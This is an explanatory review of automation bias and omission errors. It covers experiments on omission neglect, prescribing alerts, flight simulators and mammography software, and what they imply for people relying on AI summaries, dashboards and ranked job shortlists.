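# Automation bias and missing information in AI summaries, dashboards and ranked shortlists

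## What automation bias is and where information goes missing

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. The aid may be a cockpit warning system, a program that checks prescriptions, a dashboard of figures, a ranked list of job applicants, or a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers and summaries. Research on it began in aviation, where pilots in simulators followed incorrect automated advice and missed faults that triggered no alarm. It later spread to clinical decision support, the software that advises doctors on diagnoses and drugs.

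Much of that research concerns wrong advice. A different problem arises when the aid's output is accurate but omits the fact that should settle the decision. The user reads a clean paragraph or a ranked list of ten names and assumes it is complete. Fluent summaries, compact dashboards and ranked shortlists may make this problem more likely. It is hard to establish whether they do, partly because researchers use several key terms in more than one way.

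### Bias, complacency and trust

The standard definition of automation bias comes from Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in the 1990s. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) applies it to medicine, describing people who use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Michael is better than Mehmet* applies the same definition to recruitment. Under this definition, people show the bias when they rely on the cue instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. A doctor who reads an alert, looks the drug up and then agrees with the alert has not shown automation bias, even if the alert later proves wrong.

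Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. Researchers usually detect it by comparing how many malfunctions people catch when a task is automated with how many they catch when they do it by hand. Complacency can occur before the system gives any advice, as when an operator stops looking at the gauges.

Researchers disagree about how sharply to separate automation bias from complacency. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute errors from incorrect advice to automation bias and errors from missing advice to complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping phenomena with attention at the centre of both, and counts errors from missing advice as automation bias too. Romeo and Conti (2025) use the terms interchangeably in *Exploring automation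 bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. The broader use of "automation bias" suits summaries and shortlists better, because a recruiter with a shortlist reads one output and decides rather than watching a machine for malfunctions.

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow, so an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a tool they don't much trust. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly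 reliable but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. A questionnaire about trust would have poorly predicted what those judges did. The paper attributes this preference to institutional incentives, not automation bias.

### Errors by people and faults in the output

A commission error occurs when a person follows wrong advice from an automated aid even though better evidence is available. For example, a driver might follow a satnav's directions past a "Road closed" sign.

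An omission error occurs when a person fails to notice or act on something because an automated aid did not point it out. For example, someone writing a letter types "form" instead of "from". The spell-checker doesn't mark it because "form" is a word, so the writer misses the mistake and sends the letter.

Content omission is a fault in an AI's output, where relevant information from the source is missing. If a program condenses a ten-page medical letter into a paragraph and drops the sentence about a penicillin allergy, that is a content omission, whoever reads the paragraph. A doctor who then prescribes penicillin without opening the letter makes an omission error. If the doctor opens the letter and finds the allergy, there is no omission error, but the summary is still faulty.

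For Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias requires contrary evidence within the person's reach. Someone with the expertise of the role must have been able, with proper effort, to recognise that the information contradicted the aid. Evidence that would take unreasonable time or effort to obtain does not count. By this standard, a doctor who had no reasonable way to get the letter shows no automation bias, and training doctors would not recover the missing information.

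The same paper splits automation bias into a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which they see it and follow the aid anyway. Both forms include relying on an aid when it reports nothing, as well as following its advice. When information is missing, the weak form seems much more likely, since people cannot weigh a fact they have not seen. The strong form is still conceivable. For example, a reader might find the allergy in the letter and reason that the summary would have included it if it mattered.

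### Five places where information goes missing

A fact can be lost at several points before it can inform a decision. The table shows five of them, using the penicillin allergy as an example. In the table, aggregation means combining several pieces of data into one figure, and a cut-off is the point in a ranking below which items do not appear or go unread.

| Where the loss happens | How the allergy gets lost | What the user sees | Where the fact still exists |
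|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Nobody asked the patient about allergies | An empty field, or "none recorded" | With the patient |
| Reading | A nurse wrote it by hand, and the software cannot read the scan | An ordinary record; the scan appears in the list of documents | In the scan |
| Summary | The software read the note and dropped it | A smooth paragraph with no visible gap | In the full record |
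| Score | Aggregation turns the allergy and twenty other items into one figure | "Risk: low" | In the data behind the score |
| Cut-off | The allergy warning ranks sixth and the screen shows five | Five warnings, in order | One row further down |

In all five cases, everything on the screen can be true. A reviewer checking for hallucinations (statements in an AI's output that its source does not support) would find nothing to correct. The screen also looks much the same as it would for a patient with no allergy. "None recorded" can mean either that the patient reported no allergies or that nobody asked.

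Verification, which means checking the source data behind the output before deciding, can recover the missing fact in some cases. The user may find it in the full record, the inputs to a score or the next row of a list, or in a scan if they think to open it. Verification can't recover the fact if nobody asked the question that would have revealed it.

### A shortlist that loses two suitable people

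Take an employer with 200 applicants, 10 of them suitable. Software ranks all 200 and shows a recruiter a shortlist of 10. It cannot read 40 of the files, perhaps because they are scans, and gives those 40 a lower score than any file it could read. Assume that sending an unreadable file has nothing to do with being suitable. The expected number of suitable people among the unread files is then

10 × 40/200 = 2.

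The loss of two suitable people is an average. The chance that all 10 suitable people have readable files is (160/200) × (159/199) × … × (151/191), or about 10%. So the employer loses at least one suitable person about 90% of the time, and two or more about 63% of the time. If suitable applicants sent unreadable files at twice the overall rate, the expected loss would be four.

Even if the software ranks the 160 readable files perfectly, the shortlist will on average hold 8 suitable people and 2 unsuitable ones who fill the remaining places. Suppose the recruiter reads all ten applications in full and judges each one correctly, keeping eight and rejecting two. This review prevents two commission errors, but it cannot recover the two suitable people whose files the software could not read. The employer ends up with 8 of the 10 suitable applicants, the most that any review of this shortlist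 could find.

A longer shortlist would not include any unread files until it reached 161 names. Three of the losses in the table combine here. The software failed to read 40 files, unread files received the same kind of score as weak applications, and the cut-off hid them from the recruiter, who sees only ten names and their scores. Marking the 40 files as unread would at least show the recruiter which ones to check.

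The recruiter makes an omission error by not looking at the full ranking when it is one click away and the blank files are easy to spot in it. If the employer's supplier delivers only ten names, the fault lies with the system and with whoever bought it.

### How studies measure the effect

An experimenter can count errors of either kind only in cases where the aid is known to be wrong or silent. Lyell and colleagues built such cases for 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The software warned correctly in some scenarios and was off in others. In the rest, it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and a false warning about a safe one. The students knew that alerts could be wrong and could easily check a drug reference.

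This design yields two of the common measures. The first is the rate of following wrong advice. Students withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios with a false warning, compared with 7.4% when the software was off. The second is the rate of missed events. Students failed to catch the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of scenarios when the software gave no warning of it, compared with 49.1% when the software was off.

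The second comparison shows why a control without the aid matters. With the faulty software, 78% of the dangerous prescriptions went through, but nearly half would have gone through anyway, so the software accounts for about 29 percentage points. Relative to the cases students got right unaided, false warnings and missing warnings did similar damage. The software spoiled a net 61% or so of those cases where it gave a false warning and about 56% where it gave none. In percentage points, false warnings raised errors by 57 and missing warnings by 29, but the high starting rate left less room for misses to rise. Few studies allow such a calculation. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), found that few studies reported the statistical significance of the bias against a control condition.

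Even here, the experimenters removed only a warning. The students still had every fact they needed in the on-screen patient history and the complete drug reference. A summary that omits the patient's kidney disease would be a harsher test, and the 77.8% figure doesn't show how students would perform on it.

Another measure is how often people reverse a correct judgment after advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Jovchevski and colleagues count 67 of the 560 aided estimates in which the experts adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own. The change improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse, and those 38 are about 7% of all aided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues put the range in earlier medical studies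 at 6% to 11%.

That 7% can't be compared directly with the 64.3% because the pathologists' rate covers all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, while the students' rate covers only scenarios with a planted false warning. It is also disputed whether such reversals show bias, since an unsure expert may have good reason to defer to a system that usually does well. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether trust is excessive depends on the system's actual competence, whatever the user's confidence. Their reply is sound as a definition, but it doesn't settle whether a particular reversal shows bias. The AI improved the experts' performance overall. A policy of deferring to it could therefore be sensible and still spoil 38 estimates, so the reversal count is best read as a measure of harm rather than bias.

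For numerical judgments there is a finer scale, the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate,

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I).

A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI figure of 50% and settles on 40% has moved halfway toward the AI's figure, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it outright. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 across earlier research on advice, and 0.54 in a study of general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It is also undefined when the aid gives no advice, so it cannot measure omission errors.

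Researchers also record whether people looked at the information available to them. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a further analysis of the prescribing experiment, used logs of which drug pages the students opened and for how long. Students spent 34% of their task time in the drug reference with the software off, 26.6% with faulty software and 18.2% with working software. Fewer students opened the page on the dangerous medicine when the software was faulty than when it was off.

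With the faulty software, 46% of participants missed the dangerous medicine even though they had opened the page that would have exposed it, as did 35% with no software. Page counts and viewing times therefore measure only a precondition for catching an error. A procedure that makes people click through to the source may raise both without raising the number of errors caught.

The simplest measure, how often people agree with the AI, is also the least informative. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without having judged anything. They prefer to measure appropriate reliance, which means following an aid when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Overreliance then means accepting incorrect advice. This is better than counting agreement, but a summary that omits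 a patient's allergy is hard to classify as correct or incorrect if every sentence in it is true. For summaries and shortlists, overreliance also has to include following an aid that leaves out information the decision needs.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Psychology experiments without machines are the most direct test of whether people notice gaps, because researchers can remove one fact and count who notices, but they don't show how a professional behaves with a familiar system. In simulator and imaging studies, trained people use an aid whose misses the experimenter knows. The aid is often a prop, however, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that one mammography experiment measured responses to purported AI advice, not to a deployed tool. Experiments with ranked lists can shuffle the order to isolate the position effect, the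 extra attention an item gets from its place in the list, but they reveal less about people who never appear on it. Studies of AI-written advice usually plant a wrong statement, so their results bear mainly on commission errors, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent, assured text makes automation bias more likely. Evaluations of AI summaries compare the output with its source and count what is absent, but nobody makes a decision in them, so they cannot show how many readers would have checked the source. Observation of systems in use and accident reports show real consequences, but usually without a control group, and they don't capture suitable applicants whose absence nobody noticed. Trials of remedies can show that a display or a review step changed what people did, at least for the people in the trial, who are seldom the eventual users. Of the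 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI.

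## Why people overlook missing information: experiments without machines

People overlook missing information even without an automated aid. Psychologists call this omission neglect, which means failing to notice that relevant information is missing or failing to allow for it in a judgment. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) describes two ways this can happen. People may treat a description as complete without thinking about it, or they may assume that the missing information resembles what they can see, for example that a good-looking product also works well. The main experiments on omission neglect remove true information and add nothing false, so they closely match the case of a summary that is accurate but incomplete.

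### A car that will not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches, showing why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a category for all other problems. Two more groups saw versions with three of the six branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each category shown. The researchers warned them that the main categories probably did not cover everything.

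Deleting a branch from a diagram does not change how often cars fail for that reason, so its share should move to "all other problems". Students with the full diagram gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose diagram lacked the first three branches should therefore have put about 46.8% under "other", but they put 14%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for both shortened diagrams and for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and shows how much of the deleted branches' share people moved to "other".

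| Who saw the shortened diagram | Deleted branches | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" with the shortened diagram | What it should have been | Share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

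Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. But the last column shows that the mechanics did better, moving 41% of the missing share compared with 16% for students with the same diagram. The groups were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still adjusted too little.

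In a second study, students given shortened diagrams also judged starting failures less likely overall. A risk report that leaves out some causes could make the total risk look smaller in the same way.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this error. The first is availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the words "all other problems" bring few to mind. The second is ambiguity, meaning that people file a cause from a deleted branch under a remaining one, such as a loose ignition wire under "battery". The third is credibility, meaning that people assume whoever drew the diagram listed the causes that matter. They found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity added to it, but they could trace none of the error to credibility. So some of the shortfall in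 the table is probably misfiling, and the error did not require any special trust in the diagram.

Doctors similarly tend to discount possibilities that a description does not spell out. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found this in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, where they gave physicians brief clinical cases to test support theory. The theory holds that people judge an event more likely when its description lists specific possibilities than when it leaves them unstated. According to the theory, a screen that lists three diagnoses and "other" would make "other" look rarer than it is.

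### How far a missing score should move a judgment

The shares in a fault tree must add up to 100%, which makes the error easy to see. A rating of a job applicant has no such check, so detecting the error there requires a separate standard.

Suppose an employer gives equal weight to two test scores. An applicant has 90 on the first test and no score on the second. The average on both tests is 50, and the two scores are unrelated. The 90 is then no guide to the missing score, for which the best guess is the average, 50. The best estimate of the overall score is

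(90 + 50) / 2 = 70.

Someone who treats the one known score as the whole picture arrives at 90, which is 20 points too high.

Most real scores are related to some extent. If the two scores vary equally widely and have a correlation r, the best guess for the missing one (assuming a straight-line relationship) is 50 + r × (90 − 50). With a correlation of 0.3 that comes to 62, and the overall estimate becomes

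(90 + 62) / 2 = 76.

Only a perfect correlation would justify an estimate of 90. Using 90 instead of 76 can change who gets the job. A second applicant with scores of 80 and 78 has an overall score of 79, which is higher than 76 but lower than 90. The first applicant would have the higher expected score only if the correlation exceeded 0.45.

The figure of 76 is also only an average. If the missing score were 30, the applicant's overall score would be 60, and if it were 95, the overall score would be 92.5. The calculation also assumes that the score is missing for a reason unrelated to its value. Applicants who did badly on a test may prefer not to mention it, in which case even 50 is too high a guess.

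### Bicycles and cars

By this standard, a person who knows three good things about a product should rate it closer to average than a person who knows nine. In an earlier experiment, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) found that people often don't do this. Participants were given a description of a camera with either a few good features or many. Those with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated it about equally highly, and with about equal confidence, in both cases.

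*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment on why people overlook missing information. Each of 171 students read four comments about a bicycle, covering either cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, or components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the comments away and asked which features matter most when judging a bicycle in general. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they had not, whether the comments were favourable or not.

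Another experiment in the same paper borrowed the design of the fault-tree study. Ninety-eight business students read a favorable description of three features of a car, then divided 100% of importance among the car's features, excluding price. Some had a list of nine features, including the three described, and a category for all others. They gave the three a total of 34.7%. The rest had a list of only the three features and the category for all others. They gave the three 80.8%, which left 19% for everything else about the car. They also rated the car about 1.3 points higher than the first group did, on a scale from −4 to +4.

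These results suggest why missing information can be so hard to notice. People without firm criteria seem to take them from the description, which always covers the criteria it supplied. The evidence that this shift causes the higher ratings is weaker. In the car experiment, the link between the weight students gave the three features and their rating of the car was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for which list a student had seen. The groups' confidence did not differ significantly either. The experiment shows that the lower rating was more cautious, but not whether it was more accurate, because a fictional car has no known correct rating.

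A more charitable explanation is that people in conversation normally expect a speaker to mention whatever matters most, so a student might reasonably conclude that a feature in the description is important. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues reply that this would apply to experts as well, yet the experts in their bicycle experiment did not significantly favour the features they had read about. Their evidence comes from 18 people. The charitable explanation may fit AI summaries better than fault trees, because people ask for a summary in order to have the important parts picked out for them.

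### Half the arguments about a school merger

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) reports a larger experiment, about a policy decision rather than products. In it, 1,261 people in the United States read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. About half of the others read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and the rest read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate.

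The one-sided articles strongly affected the recommendations. About 55% of the control group recommended the merger, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for it and 23% of people who had read only the arguments against it. Yet people who had read only one side rated their information as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and the two groups' ratings of their own competence to decide were statistically equivalent. The people with less information were more confident in their recommendation, at 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for the control group. Gehlbach and colleagues call this the illusion of information adequacy.

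Under the illusion, people can evidently feel ready to decide while recognizing that they have more to learn. On average, participants put themselves near the middle of the scale when asked whether they still had questions, and at about 70 out of 100 when asked how curious they would be to read a second article.

Half the people with one-sided articles went on to read the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first opinions would be hard to reverse, but the results did not support this. About a third of these readers changed their recommendation, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67. With the two one-sided groups combined, 52% then recommended the merger, close to the control group's 55%. That similarity is weak evidence, because the two groups' opposite leanings would have averaged out at about 55% before the second article too. The changes of mind are better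 evidence that supplying the missing facts helps, at least on a fictional issue where people have no earlier opinion to defend.

The paper raises the objection that the readers had no way of knowing the researchers had withheld anything. This limits what the experiment can establish about carelessness. The experiment is no less relevant to AI summaries, because their readers often have no way of knowing that something was left out either.

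### Ease of reading

Fluent summaries may add to the problem because people can mistake processing fluency, the feeling that something is easy to read or take in, for a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read on a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at about the chance rate.

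The effect may depend on contrast with what came before. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008), in *Discrepant Fluency Increases Subjective Truth*, found that people judged a statement to be truer when it was easier to read than the ones just before it. If that holds more widely, a doctor who reads equally polished summaries all day may be less affected than one who reads a polished summary among scrawled notes.

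Judging a statement true is different from judging an account complete, and an experiment on lectures comes a little closer to the second. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Carpenter, Wilford and colleagues, 2013), students watched a short video of a lecturer who delivered the same script either smoothly or haltingly. Those who saw the smooth version expected to remember more, but they remembered about as much as the others. Readers of fluent AI text might likewise mistake ease of reading for a full grasp of the case, but the experiment removed no facts from the script, so it did not test whether students would notice a gap.

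If people are careless when text is easy to read, making it harder to read might make them more careful. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) reported this effect in *Overcoming Intuition*. They gave 40 Princeton students three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. The share of students who got at least one puzzle wrong was 90% with ordinary type and 35% with small, pale type that was hard to read.

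The result did not hold up. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found that hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly but had no effect on the number of correct answers. A meta-analysis of research on learning by Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018) found that hard-to-read text improved neither recall nor the ability to apply what students had read. Employers therefore have little reason to expect that printing summaries in hard-to-read type would make recruiters more careful.

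Research on fault trees provides the most direct link between ease and missing information, although it concerns ease of recall rather than ease of reading. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who came up with fewer reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who came up with more. Thinking of many reasons felt hard, and people took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. People who knew the subject well relied on the reasons they had recalled rather than on how hard the task felt.

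### When people notice a gap

Comparing options can show people what a description leaves out. In the remaining experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 83 students rated a car based on three good features. Some also read about a second car with six other good features. On the scale from −4 to +4, the first car averaged 1.29 when presented alone and 0.66 when presented with the second. Unlike students who read about only the first car, those who read about both did not treat its three features as more important than the other features.

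In *More than Meets the Eye* (1985), people rated televisions less favourably the more information was missing, which seems to contradict omission neglect. This may be because the descriptions varied in how much they covered. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that people allow for the amount of information when they can compare a fuller description with a thinner one, but often fail to when they judge one item alone. Someone reading a single AI summary has no fuller description to compare it with.

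People can judge options poorly even when they know that information is missing. Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, studied about 3,000 people at an airport and a science museum. They told people that some information might be missing and marked each gap with dashes or the words "Information Unavailable". One problem described three health clubs, A, B and C, by three features. Each club lacked information on a different feature, so any two clubs could be compared directly on only one. People tended to give extra weight to that shared feature. If A beats B on the feature they share, B beats C on theirs, and C beats A on theirs, this tendency can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which cannot all fit in one consistent ranking.

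People also interpreted missing information in ways that supported their choice. Someone who leaned toward Club A might dismiss its unknown driving time as unimportant, while someone who leaned against it might treat the same gap as serious. A recruiter could do the same with two applicants. Suppose three unrelated, equally weighted tests each have an average score of 50. One applicant has 60 and 80 on the first two, and the other has 65 on the first and 50 on the third. The second applicant leads on the only test for which both have scores, but if each missing score is replaced with 50, the first applicant totals 190 and the second 165.

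Knowing the subject helps somewhat. In the bicycle experiment, students who knew little named, on average, 2.31 of the features they had read about and 1.00 of the features they had not. For the 18 students who knew most, the figures were 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the mechanics' results, this suggests that experts neglect omissions less than beginners do, though the samples are too small to say by how much.

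Thinking about what a decision requires before making it also seems to help. The students who weighed all nine features before rating the car gave it lower marks and thought the description less sufficient. Kivetz and Simonson likewise found that people who considered the importance of each feature before choosing were less affected by missing information. In the car experiment, though, the researchers supplied the list. The fault-tree result on ease of recall suggests that asking beginners to write their own could backfire if they struggle to think of items and conclude that little is missing. A short checklist from someone who knows the subject looks safer.

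### From consumer products to professional work

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers who rated fictional things with nothing at stake and had no way to look up what was missing. A recruiter or a doctor usually has more at stake and can often open the file, so the effect could well be smaller at work. But access to the facts is not enough by itself. The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues often missed the dangerous medicine even though they had a full drug reference. Professionals are also busy, and *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* lists mental load among the things that affect whether people notice missing information.

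Professional knowledge should help most when the missing information is of a familiar kind. A doctor knows that every patient record should cover allergies, and may notice when a summary leaves them out. But the doctor has no reason to expect a sentence such as "his daughter says he stopped taking the tablets in May". No checklist would include it, and the summary looks complete without it. Bicycle features and causes of engine trouble are all familiar kinds of information, so these experiments probably understate how hard it is for an expert to notice that a fact peculiar to one case is missing.

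Another difference is that a professional who uses the same tool every day may have good grounds for assuming that what it doesn't mention isn't there, depending on how often it leaves things out. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a drug allergy, and a summary tool mentions 95% of the allergies in the records and never invents one. Then 905 summaries mention no allergy, and 5 of those patients have one, a risk of about 0.6%. If the tool mentions only 60% of allergies, 940 summaries mention none, and 40 of those patients have one, a risk of about 4.3%. A summary that mentions no allergy looks the same in both cases. A doctor could find out which kind of tool it is by checking a sample of summaries against the records, but would learn this only slowly from everyday use, because most missing allergies cause no harm that anyone traces back to the summary.

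## Flight simulator and medical imaging experiments: missing what the aid misses

An automated aid gives people another reason to overlook things, because they may take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists tested this in flight simulators in the late 1990s, and a London team tested it on breast X-rays a few years later. In each experiment, the aid failed to point out a problem that people could still have found in the evidence in front of them. The results therefore concern omission errors, not content omission. Research on automation bias still builds on these studies.

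### A monitor that missed six events

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid that monitored the instruments. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each watched a screen divided into four parts. In one, they used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. In another, the aircraft moved across a map past red and blue triangles, and the students had to press a matching button at each one. In the third, they had to press a button when a gauge moved into a red zone, where it stayed for only ten seconds. The fourth showed messages from the aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. Half the students had the aid.

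The students dealt with 100 events over eight flights. The aid announced 88 of them correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Every student with the aid remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate.

| Events | Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
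|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | Correct responses | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | Events missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | Wrong instructions followed | 3.92 | – |
| All 100 | Correct responses | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce. Students without it missed only 3% of them, so the events were evidently easy enough to spot while steering. The 41% figure is conservative, because Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student did nothing. Commission errors were even more common. Students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauge or map contradicted each one, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

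According to the article's abstract, people without the aid outperformed people with it. This is true of the events where the aid failed, but over all 100 events the students with the aid gave about five more correct responses. They gave about 11 more on the events it announced correctly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held and every event mattered equally, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about 20% of events. But events rarely matter equally. If a mistake on one of the 12 failures did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere, the aid would do more harm than good even at its current 12% failure rate.

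Although the students with the aid watched the gauges less closely, they steered no more accurately than those without it and found the task just as difficult.

### Professional pilots

Students have little training and nothing at stake, so pilots may behave differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

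Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who acts on a false warning may therefore sincerely report having confirmed it. This makes people's accounts of what they checked poor evidence, and suggests that asking a recruiter or a doctor to explain a decision afterwards would not reliably reveal that they never looked at the source.

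### Cancers the software did not mark

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). The person reading the mammogram then judges whether the marked areas are cancer. The version they studied placed about two marks per case on average, many of them on harmless features, so a case without any marks stood out.

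A British trial of the software with 50 readers had found no significant effect on their average accuracy. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how readers respond to a miss. Alberdi and colleagues therefore gave 20 readers from that trial a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and marked nothing on the other nine. The readers decided whether to recall each woman for further tests.

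The readers recalled so few of the women with cancer that Alberdi and colleagues wondered whether the cases were too hard. They gave the same 60 cases to 19 other readers, who had no software. The table shows how often readers recalled women who had cancer.

| What the software had done | Readers with the software | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer correctly (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
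| Marked only the wrong places (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

Alberdi and colleagues classed six of the cancers as probably undetectable on the films, based on the answers of six experienced readers who looked at them again knowing where each cancer was. Once those six cancers were excluded, the detection rate for unmarked cancers was 33% with the software and 54% without it. The difference remained statistically significant, but it is based on only five cancers, one of which accounts for about half the correct decisions by readers with the software.

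Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the software also did 9 percentage points worse on cancers that it had marked correctly, where it should have helped them. That difference could be due to chance, or the group may have been weaker or more cautious. Subtracting those 9 points from the 21-point gap on the five unmarked cancers gives a rough estimate of 12 points for the effect of the missing marks, which is probably fairer to the software than the full gap.

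Readers with the software also recalled fewer healthy women. When a healthy woman's films had no marks, they correctly decided against recall 94% of the time, compared with 88% for readers without it. This would be expected if readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, because they would then recall fewer women whether or not they had cancer. A hospital that looked only at false alarms would conclude that the software was helping.

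Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or may have found something doubtful and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Readers were told to study the films before looking at the software's output. Those who did would have found many abnormalities before knowing whether the software had marked them, which makes the second explanation plausible. Such dismissals would be a case of the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe.

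Half the women in the set had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and readers may behave differently when cancer is rare. Both groups saw the same cases, so the high proportion of cancers cannot easily explain the difference between them, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a clinic.

### Wrong advice and the value of experience

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, systematically reviewed 74 early studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. In most of them, decision aids improved performance overall. From a handful of the healthcare studies, they calculated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no aid. The increase is relative, so doctors who would get 20 of 100 such cases wrong by themselves would get about 25 wrong with the advice. The calculation covers only commission errors, so it doesn't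 measure the harm done when an aid fails to flag a problem.

Later experiments, including the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, confirmed both kinds of error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on commission errors by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

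Experience therefore helped the radiologists resist bad advice, but it may not help people catch what an aid leaves out. In Mosier's research, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than others. Perhaps experience makes people better at judging the evidence they examine, while years with a reliable system teach them that they seldom need to examine it. The studies differ in too many ways to settle this, but employers should be wary of assuming that senior staff will spot what a summary omits.

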